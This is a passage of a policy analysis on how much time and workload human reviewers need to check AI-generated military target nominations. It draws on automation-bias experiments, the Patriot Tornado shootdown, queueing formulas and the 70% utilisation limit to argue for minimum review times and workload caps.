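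Other driving research points to somewhat longer times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds.

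A larger problem is that seeing traffic is not much like judging whether a person is a fighter. Everything the participants needed was on the screen, and the researchers could check each car's position. The task was mostly perception, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged, and participants did not have to interpret what they saw. A reviewer of a Lavender nomination could remember every item in the file perfectly and still be wrong, because phone records don't show whether a man who often changes phones belongs to Hamas. The driving research is more relevant to an operator watching live video of a moving vehicle. Even there, it indicates how long the operator needs to locate the vehicle, and identifying the people inside may take far longer.

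The study also found, as a minor result, that participants who felt short of time did not necessarily perform worse. Anyone testing a time rule should therefore count reviewers' errors as well as ask them whether they have enough time.

ARI bases the upper end of its range on research into combat identification, from which it infers that waiting more than about ten seconds can do real harm. The experiment, reported in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), tested the effect of outdated information, not of waiting longer to decide. Twenty-four volunteers played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot enemies but not friendly troops. They had a simulated handheld map that showed where friendly soldiers were. When the map ran ten seconds behind events, the volunteers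 shot more friendly soldiers, even if the researchers had warned them about the delay. They still shot more than 90% of the enemies.

The ten seconds in this experiment were the age of the information on the map, not time spent deciding. Bryant and Smith called this interval "somewhat arbitrary" and did not analyse response times. Their result does not show that a longer review is harmful, but it suggests that a time rule should also require a fresh look immediately before approval, because a street may change while a reviewer spends ten minutes studying a photograph of it.

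### The Patriot crew's minute

ARI's third piece of evidence is a mistake from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March, an American crew operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile's impact. It cites *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an essay by a US Army psychologist who studied the system for more than 35 years.

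Official accounts give the crew longer to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, puts the time at about one minute. FlightGlobal reported slightly less than a minute, and Hawley quotes an American general describing the crews' work as long boredom followed by "one minute of panic". If the inquiry was right, the crew had about twelve times ARI's minimum and still made the mistake.

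The Tornado was descending towards its base when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without alerting the men on board. The Patriot crew then fired to defend themselves. US Central Command found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

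The British inquiry nevertheless provides a better argument for delay than the driving research does. It concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have saved the two men by giving new evidence time to arrive, even if the crew had not thought any harder. The useful length of a delay would then depend on how soon the evidence changes. That may be well under a minute for a descending aircraft, but if software has wrongly linked a house to a militant, nothing new may appear in an hour unless somebody looks for it.

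The Ministry of Defence also listed causes that a delay would not have removed. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. ARI's rule might not have applied anyway, because it excludes the interception of incoming weapons, which is what the crew believed they were doing.

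Hawley recounts that commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a "second look" before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered crews to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready and destroyed a US Navy F-18. A minimum review time could fail in the same way if it delayed formal approval but another command could still start the attack.

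### Times graded by target

Graded review times would avoid applying one minimum to very different targets. ARI partly accepts grading, since it would let the armed services and commanders require longer windows where an action is hard to reverse, where many civilians are present or where the type of target is especially ambiguous. A force could write these differences into the rule itself. The times below are invented to show the form of a graded rule, and no experiment supports them.

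| Nomination | Civilians unlikely nearby | Civilians likely nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly military equipment, such as a howitzer | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Building with a suspected military use | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Person identified from phone or other records | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

Grading has a serious weakness when the software supplies the grade. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry, the reviewer gets the short time meant for military equipment, even though the case needs the long one. Something similar happened to the Tornado, when the computer's misclassification also brought the aircraft under the rules for urgent self-defence. In northern Gaza, a program that missed children without phones could likewise have graded a crowded building as holding few civilians.

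A partial remedy is to start every nomination at the longest review time and let the reviewer shorten it only after confirming the category from something other than the software's label. An up-to-date map of built-up areas would be enough in some cases, because it doesn't depend on how an algorithm classified one photograph. This would slow the easy cases only a little, since a reviewer can see at a glance that a howitzer stands alone in a desert.

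### Times built up from checks

Another way to set the minimum is to list the checks the reviewer must do and add up their times. Suppose software nominates a house as a weapons store. The five checks below are plausible, but their times are again only illustrative.

| Check | Illustrative active time |
|---|---|
| Read the sources behind the nomination and note why the software made it | 3 minutes |
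| Confirm the location and the date of the latest image | 1 minute |
| Compare the location with a list of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools | 1 minute |
| Watch recent video for signs of civilians | 5 minutes |
| Look for confirmation in a source the software did not use | 5 minutes |
| Total | 15 minutes |

None of these checks would fit into five seconds, and only a very quick look at the map would fit into 20. If two analysts shared the work, with one reading the sources, confirming the image and watching the video while the other did the remaining two checks, they would finish in nine elapsed minutes but still use 15 active minutes. The total excludes waiting. If the last check required a new drone flight, the answer might take hours, and the reviewer could work on other files in the meantime.

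A force could replace the invented times with measured ones by timing trained reviewers on practice files. It would then have to choose whether to set the minimum at the average time or at the fastest time in which anyone completed the checks properly. The average would make quick reviewers wait after they had finished, while the fastest time would catch only people who had skipped something, which is probably what a minimum should do. Experiments on whether extra time reduces errors would help show whether the checks are worth the time they take.

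A minimum review time is useful even if a force requires specific checks, because a reviewer can tick five boxes in ten seconds. With a minimum in place, ticking the boxes quickly saves no time, so the reviewer has less reason to pretend to have done the checks. The checklist covers only the errors that the people who wrote it thought of. The Patriot crew did query the Tornado, but the procedure failed because it counted silence as a sign of an enemy, and a fault had caused the silence.

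### Arbitrary numbers and minimums that become the norm

Any minimum is arbitrary in the sense that no evidence could show that 15 minutes is right and 14 is wrong. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but legislators set them because drivers and police need to know where the line is. They can defend a figure if it lies in a sensible range, and they can revise it. Five seconds is outside that range. ARI itself writes that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in time. A minimum that adds up the time needed for each check is easier to defend, because anyone who thinks it too long can identify the check that should be shortened or dropped. It is also easier to update, since the total falls by a minute if a new tool compares locations with the protected list instantly.

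More worryingly, the minimum might become the normal review time. A commander under pressure might tell reviewers that the law requires five seconds and that anything longer is a waste. ARI answers that a minimum does not prevent longer reviews, which is legally correct but does not address how organisations behave. Hawley saw minimum standards become targets in the Patriot force. Before the 2003 war, training focused on getting crews certified, and success in routine drills became the working measure of readiness. Officials also said the system was under "positive human control" when this meant little more than having somebody at the console.

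Three measures would make this drift less likely. The rule could state that meeting the minimum does not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The screen could omit a countdown, since a countdown would invite reviewers to wait for zero. Supervisors could also check the distribution of review times. If most approvals came within a few seconds of the minimum, on easy and difficult targets alike, reviewers would probably be approving when the minimum expired rather than when they had finished assessing the target.

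None of these measures is certain to work, so it would be prudent to set the minimum on the assumption that many reviewers will never exceed it. On that assumption, five seconds is too short for nearly any nomination that a person has time to review. Fifteen minutes might be enough for the house in the example, if the reviewer spends them on the five checks.

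## Whether more time helps reviewers catch errors

When people have less time to check a machine's advice, they usually rely on it more, and in some experiments they also missed more of its mistakes. Even in the slowest of these experiments, people spent only about a minute on each decision, so the results cannot show whether reviewers would catch more errors with 15 minutes on a suspected weapons store than with five. The results are more useful for judging fast reviews, such as the 20 seconds reported for Lavender or the 45 seconds estimated for Maven.

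### Cadets, aircrew and civilians

In the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time, and about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

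That increase does not isolate the effect of time, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. The time limit also applied to the first identification, before any advice appeared.

In the 2026 follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

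| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. Kahn and colleagues describe the second row as rejection of correct advice, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the 44.4% seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

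In practice, the civilians barely did better than chance, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. But the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. They think the cadets' military and AI education may explain it, though they could not prove this.

A French experiment gives more direct evidence about training. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) put 40 military aircrew in a flight simulator. While flying, they had up to 10 seconds to check each statement from a drone about where a target lay relative to a landmark. Half the statements were false, and at first the crews did little better than chance. Eighteen of them then practised for 45 minutes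 with feedback. The next day their error rate had fallen from 48% to 25%, while that of the untrained crews had fallen only from 51% to 43%. The trained crews also answered faster, in about 6 seconds instead of 7.5, so they didn't need extra time to make fewer errors on this task.

None of these three studies tested long reviews or compared different time limits on the same material.

### Experiments that vary the time

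Early research gave some support to people who favour speed. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated target-detection aid when they were under time pressure. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Rice and Keller, 2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people in a hurry followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The follow-up suggested that hurrying helped only when the target was hard to find.

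These results are the best evidence against a minimum review time. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, extra time may lead the reviewer to reject correct nominations. But a score that counts all errors equally is a poor measure for targeting, where wrongly approving a family's house is much worse than wrongly rejecting an empty warehouse.

Later experiments were less favourable to speed. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. In one experiment, the automated aid's advice came before the person's own inspection, and people did worse with less time whether or not they had the aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure harmed only the people working without the aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

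In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that the participants noticed fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

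Salatino and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a real strike decision. They asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators, with 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the dilemmas. The researchers reported no effect of time on these choices. Participants felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15, and less responsible with AI advice than without it. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI, but they did not report how often participants followed bad advice.

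Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how time pressure affects people's reliance on poor AI recommendations. Participants used logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, helped by an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, though they could go over the limit. In one experiment, 316 people worked either with or without the countdown throughout. The countdown made people follow poor recommendations more often when they saw the AI's answer at the start.

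In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same team did not find a significant increase. In that version, participants alternated between five-minute periods with and without the clock, and those who had worked with it stayed fast after it disappeared. A new minimum review time could run into the same problem. A reviewer who has spent months approving a target every 45 seconds might not examine files more closely just because the approval button stays locked for longer.

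The most informative recent study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

The researchers looked for cases in which an expert had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, and then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. In those cases, the experts' answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown, because across all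 the images they moved significantly closer to its estimates.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because of what they measured. If Rosbach and colleagues had recorded only whether experts crossed the threshold, they would have found no effect of time pressure. But the experts' percentage estimates moved towards the AI's even when they did not cross the threshold. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a nomination may be influenced in the same way without the records showing it.

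Later researchers have also interpreted the luggage experiments in opposite ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely less on automation under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rieger and Manzey's own summary describes how well people performed, not how much they relied on the aid. A hurried person can rely on an aid as much as before and still do worse because they have seen less of the suitcase.

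The aid's reliability explains much of the remaining variation in results. Following a machine more often improves results if the machine is right more often than the person, and otherwise worsens them. Rice and colleagues found both effects in a single study. The timing of the advice also matters, because people who have already formed a view can compare the advice with it.

The evidence suggests that time pressure tends to make people rely more on machines. How much harm this does depends on how often the machine is wrong and whether the person could have noticed the error.

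### Making people wait

A minimum review time differs from removing a deadline because it makes people wait even when they have finished. Rastogi and colleagues tested something close to such a rule in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures, and showed them an AI's prediction for each student. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of its predictions in the main test were right. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on until the time had passed.

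The researchers had deliberately reversed some correct predictions in cases where a trained person should have been able to spot the error. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the remaining cases they disagreed roughly 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra seconds did not seem to make them more suspicious of predictions in general.

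If the same improvement held for 1,000 machine-nominated targets with the 10% error rate reported for Lavender, reviewers would catch 67 of the 100 false nominations instead of 48. The extra 15 seconds per target would add about four hours in total, or roughly 13 minutes for each additional error caught, which would be well worth the time. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because errors were far more common in the experiment and people find rare errors harder to notice.

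The design also leaves some doubt about whether being made to wait helped. The allotted time seems to have been a maximum as well as a minimum, so participants with 10 seconds may have had too little time to read the file. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available. The result is good evidence that 10 seconds was too short for this task, but weaker evidence that making people spend longer on a file than they want to makes them think harder.

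A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether time helps more when it goes to the cases where the AI is least sure. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a real chance of correcting it. The table gives their accuracy on cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
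| AI prediction, same time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI prediction, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with a notice of whether the AI's confidence was high or low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Extra time with a notice helped, but it is unclear from the experiment whether the notice would have worked as well without the extra time. The group with the notice still recovered less than a third of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the AI's prediction. People who never saw the prediction did much better on these cases in the same 25 seconds.

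Across all cases, the groups with and without the AI were about equally accurate, because the AI also led people to some correct answers. The cases in the table matter more for a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's errors.

In the same experiment, people who got more time for the doubtful cases without being told why agreed with the AI less often on the cases where it was confident. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses may have made the AI look worse than it was. A force that adopts graded review times would be wise to tell reviewers how it set them.

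### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If seeing the answer first is the problem, a force could delay showing it. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues (2019) that made people spend time on a decision before the machine's prediction appeared. Like a minimum review time, this imposes a wait, but the wait comes before the person has a prediction to agree with.

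Buçinca and colleagues (2021) went further and required people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They called this kind of design a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people reason. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the design reduced overreliance on the AI, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Swaroop and colleagues' results partly support having people answer before they see the AI's answer. In the first experiment, without time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer at the start followed its inferior or wrong recommendations 51% of the time, compared with 37% for people who answered first. Answering first took 65 seconds per case, compared with 48. In the second experiment, answering first made no significant difference without time pressure but reduced overreliance under it. Answering first may therefore help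 most on busy shifts, when commanders would also be most tempted to drop it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that most reduce overreliance on AI are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. This failure is a warning for targeting, because deciding whether a man is a militant also depends on indirect evidence.

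Explanations of the machine's reasoning are not a dependable substitute for more time. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. An explanation that points to one corner of a photograph might meet that condition, but a list of the 40 phone contacts that raised a man's score probably would not.

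Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is also awkward to apply to nominations. In the experiments, participants had to decide every case, and only then saw the AI's answer. A machine-nominated target reaches the reviewer only because the software has selected it, so the reviewer already knows the software's answer. A force could avoid this by mixing nominated places with similar places that the software had not nominated, removing the labels and asking the reviewer to describe what is there. The reviewer would see which places were nominated only after recording an answer. Examining the extra places would add work, but a force could reserve this method for nominations of people and occupied buildings.

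### Evidence, a reason to look and the power to refuse

Rastogi and colleagues' mathematical model helps explain when time can be useful. Applied to a person whom software has nominated as a fighter, it gives the reviewer's belief as odds:

odds = F^a × M^b × P^c

F is how much more likely the file's contents would be if the man were a fighter than if he were not. M is the same ratio for the machine's nomination, and P is the odds that he is a fighter before the reviewer saw either. The exponents a, b and c measure how much weight the reviewer gives to each. For an unbiased reviewer, all three equal 1. A reviewer who gives the machine's nomination too much weight has b above 1.

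Suppose the prior odds that a man is a fighter are even and the machine's nomination favours "fighter" by nine to one (the numbers here are invented). His file contains a hospital rota listing him as an ambulance driver, which is 20 times more likely if he is not a fighter. An unbiased reviewer, for whom b is 1, multiplies 9 by 1/20, gets odds of 0.45 and rejects the nomination. A reviewer for whom b is 2 squares the 9 to get 81, ends up with odds of about four to one and approves it. More review time would save the driver's life if it lowered b to 1.

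Without the rota, the reviewer has only phone records that fit a driver and a fighter equally well. F is then 1, whatever weight the reviewer gives it. The odds are nine to one without bias and 81 to one with it, so the reviewer approves the strike either way. More time might make the reviewer less certain, but it could not reveal that this nomination was one of the false ones. More time can also fail to help when people watch a target for hours and keep misreading what they see, as American forces did before a drone strike killed an aid worker and his relatives in Kabul in 2021.

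The model also assumes that the reviewer treats the file and the machine's answer as independent evidence. If the software made its nomination from phone records that are also in the file, a reviewer who finds them convincing is counting them twice. Extra time on those records could then make the reviewer more confident in a mistake.

To catch errors, reviewers therefore first need other evidence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human watches the video and sees that there is no weapon. A few seconds might be enough for that check because the video can show whether the person is armed.

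Reviewers also need a reason to look for errors. In the second student experiment, participants had useful facts that the AI lacked and 25 seconds to consider them, but they corrected noticeably more errors only when they saw a notice that the AI was unsure. Software can give this warning only when it detects its own uncertainty. When it is confident but wrong, the reason to look would have to come from elsewhere, such as a required check or a supervisor who asks what the reviewer found.

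The power to refuse is harder to study in a laboratory. Wood and Rebera argue that putting a person in the decision process does not ensure that the person can intervene. In the experiments described here, participants could reject the machine's advice without angering a commander or slowing an operation. No researcher varied the consequences of refusing, so the results probably overstate what extra time would achieve in a unit where reviewers must justify rejections but not approvals.

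### From the laboratory to targeting

The experiments' main finding is that hurried people rely more on machines, and this probably applies to targeting too. It has appeared among students, online volunteers and medical specialists doing very different tasks. But a force cannot use the effect sizes, such as a rise from 48% to 67% in one prediction task, to estimate how many more false nominations its analysts would catch in 25 seconds.

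Professional reviewers may do better than most participants. The cadets resisted wrong advice more often than the civilians, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But experience did not make the pathologists immune, even though most had more than 15 years of it. Greater confidence while using the AI also went with greater reliance on it, so a force should not treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence of an independent review.

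Real stakes could change the results in either direction. An analyst who knows that people may die has more reason to be careful than a volunteer competing for a $3 bonus, but may also fear that rejecting a real launcher will get soldiers killed. The Belgian experiment came closest to reproducing this conflict, but no lives depended on its participants' choices.

As in the driving studies, the researchers knew the right answers. The French aircrew improved so quickly partly because they received feedback after every practice case. In targeting, whether a man belonged to an armed group may never be known, so reviewers rarely learn from their mistakes.

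A military could fill the biggest gap in this research fairly cheaply. It could take old targeting files whose outcomes investigators had established, add convincing false nominations, and give them to working analysts for one, five or 15 minutes. Half the analysts would see only the software's sources, and the other half could also consult independent ones. If only the analysts with independent sources caught more errors when given more time, the military would know that a longer minimum review time was worth having only if reviewers also had independent sources.

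## Workload caps: how many targets one person can review

A minimum review time limits how fast a reviewer may deal with each target, while a workload cap limits how many targets the reviewer handles in an hour or a shift. The cap therefore also limits how tired or bored the reviewer is by the last target. Outside the military, for example, American law limits how many cervical smears a laboratory worker may screen in a day.

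A minimum of ten active minutes per target limits a reviewer to six an hour. But it doesn't limit the length of the shift, so a reviewer who worked for 12 hours could decide 72 targets, the last few after 11 hours of work. A cap of 48 targets per eight-hour shift allows the same average pace, but a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each could decide all 48 in the first 16 minutes.

A cap is especially useful if the minimum review time counts only elapsed time, because a reviewer who opened files 20 at a time could then get through 120 in an hour. An hourly cap of six would prevent this without anyone having to measure whether the reviewer was paying attention.

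### Reviewers, queues and waiting

The number of reviewers a force needs depends on how many nominations arrive and how long each review takes. If λ is the number of nominations an hour, s the hours each review takes and m the number of reviewers on duty, then their utilisation, the share of their working time that nominations take up, is

ρ = λs / m

If 12 nominations arrive each hour, each takes ten minutes to review, and three reviewers share the work, then ρ, the share of the reviewers' time that the work requires, is 12 × 1/6 ÷ 3, or about 67%. If ρ is above 100%, nominations arrive faster than the reviewers can finish them, and the backlog keeps growing.

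Queues become long well before a reviewer is busy all the time, because nominations arrive in bursts and some files take longer than others. If nominations arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula for a single reviewer gives an average wait of s × ρ/(1 − ρ) before a review begins, where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, the wait is ten minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 23 minutes at 70%, an hour and a half at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

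The table applies the first formula to the published figures for Maven and the war with Iran. The review times are invented, so the results illustrate scale and are not estimates of what any force does.

| Work arriving | Time per review | Reviewers on duty, working without pause | Reviewers on duty at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nominations an hour | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 8 |
| 1,000 nominations an hour | 10 minutes | 167 | 238 |
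| 5,000 nominations a day | 10 minutes | 35 | 50 |
| 1,000 strikes in 24 hours | 30 minutes | 21 | 30 |
| 2,000 strikes in 96 hours | 30 minutes | 10 | 15 |

Six people spending 20 seconds on each nomination could keep up with 1,000 an hour, which helps explain why very short reviews are tempting. Ten-minute reviews would take 238people at 70% utilisation. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts would take 714, more than twice the roughly 300 soldiers who staffed Israel's "target factory" early in the war in Gaza.

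Reviewing only the targets that a commander intends to strike would take far less time. Two thousand strikes in 96 hours is about 21 an hour, and 15 reviewers on duty could give each one half an hour. If they rejected one target in ten and planners had to replace it, the force would need 17 reviewers. The 2,000 reviews would take about 1,000 hours, roughly what six people work in a month. Staff could do much of this work before a war for fixed sites such as airfields, but they would need to check those targets again shortly before the attack.

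Relatively few reviewers could therefore check every strike thoroughly, while checking every nomination as thoroughly would need a large organisation. Reviewing only strikes would keep most of the protection for civilians, because a false nomination that nobody acts on doesn't kill anyone. But the review would come late, when a commander may already have assigned an aircraft and be less willing to accept a refusal.

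Even the larger number, 238 reviewers, is not absurd. It is about an eighth of the size of the targeting cell used in 2003, which the 18th Airborne Corps matched with 20 people using Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite an official statement that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, although having an account doesn't mean that someone can identify a target. If all 20 people in the Maven cell spent all their time reviewing 1,000 nominations an hour, each nomination would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At 70% utilisation, it would get 50 seconds. A force without enough reviewers could also set the software to nominate fewer targets, as Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* for hospitals and other services short of capacity.

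When reviewers share a queue, whoever is free takes the next file, so a large team needs less slack than a small one to keep waits short. With 175 reviewers for the 1,000 ten-minute reviews an hour, each would be busy 95% of the time, but a file would wait only about half a minute on average. On the smaller team for strikes, ten reviewers could finish 20 half-hour reviews an hour and would be 80 files behind after 96 hours. With 11, the average wait would be about 40 minutes, and with 15 it would be about one minute. Since waits on the large team are already short with 175 reviewers, the reason to hire 238 has to be that people review badly when they are busy almost all the time.

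### The 70% limit

Most of the evidence for that comes from people who direct aircraft, drones and missiles. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the limit to a 1978 study by Schmidt, which used air traffic control simulations and a queueing model. Delays grew rapidly as the share of time controllers were busy rose from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles, and deteriorated when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and colleagues found a similar effect in 2010 among operators who used planning software to control several drones.

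Other experiments make the limit look less firm. A test with 42 students at the University of Virginia did not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles one person could manage. At the US Air Force's research laboratory, Carretta, Warfield and Patzek gave operators 4, 8 or 16 munitions that could search for ground targets. The number of munitions did not affect how often the munitions hit their targets, but operators acquired targets less efficiently when they controlled more munitions.

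Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. They varied the length of the breaks and calculated each student's utilisation, the share of time spent busy since the start of the last break. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from about 28% at one-third utilisation to 36% at 90%, with no sudden jump at 70%. Errors also did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes. This is reassuring about short bursts of work, but the trials were too short for a force to infer much about an eight-hour shift.

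Part of the 70% effect may come from queueing rather than a change in the operator's mind. As utilisation rises from 65% to 75%, the average wait in the single-reviewer formula grows from 1.9 to 3 times the length of a task. An air traffic controller who reaches a problem late may already have failed because the aircraft have kept moving, but a warehouse is usually still there when a reviewer reaches its file an hour late. The limit therefore probably applies better to moving targets than to fixed ones.

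Busy time is also an imperfect measure of mental strain. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes that mental workload has resisted precise definition, and that some researchers use the term for the demands of a task while others use it for the effort a person makes to meet them. Ten minutes of checking that a howitzer stands alone in a desert counts as much towards utilisation as ten minutes of deciding whether a man is a fighter, but the second task would exhaust most people sooner.

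A figure of 70% is still sensible for planning because it leaves a reviewer about 18 minutes in each hour for breaks, handing over work and asking a colleague about a doubtful photograph. But the evidence doesn't show that a reviewer at 69% is safe or that one at 75% is dangerous.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have another way to estimate how much one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula gives the number of robots that one operator can control:

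FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can manage, is ten.

This is a maximum for an operator who never pauses. Ten drones that each need one minute in every ten take up all the operator's time, so at 70% utilisation the number falls to seven. The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone at exactly the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Counting these waits reduced the predicted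 capacity by up to 67%. In the example, two minutes of waiting would reduce the fan-out from ten (9/1 + 1) to four (9/3 + 1).

Fan-out doesn't fit an ordinary review very well, since a drone needs attention repeatedly while a nomination may need only one decision. It becomes useful if reviewers remain responsible for a target until the strike. Suppose they must take a fresh two-minute look at each approved target every 20 minutes, in case civilians have arrived. Each target then goes 18 minutes between looks, so the fan-out is 18/2 + 1, or ten, and someone with ten approved targets would have no time for new nominations. A cap on new decisions alone would leave out these repeat looks, so a force that requires them should also cap the number of targets one person has open.

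### Attention over a long shift

People who watch for occasional signals tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. The signals in his experiment were fleeting, as they are in most vigilance experiments, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises this difference. Most nomination files are more like the medical image, so the vigilance research applies most directly to reviewers who watch live drone video.

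Too little work can also be a problem. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied people who supervised a network of unmanned vehicles on a long simulated mission to find, track and destroy targets. An automated planner did much of the work. The operators were distracted most of the time and gave the mission less attention with each hour. But their performance did not necessarily suffer, and some did better than people who had a moderate workload in an earlier study. The best performers either concentrated intensely or switched between tasks in a way that kept them engaged.

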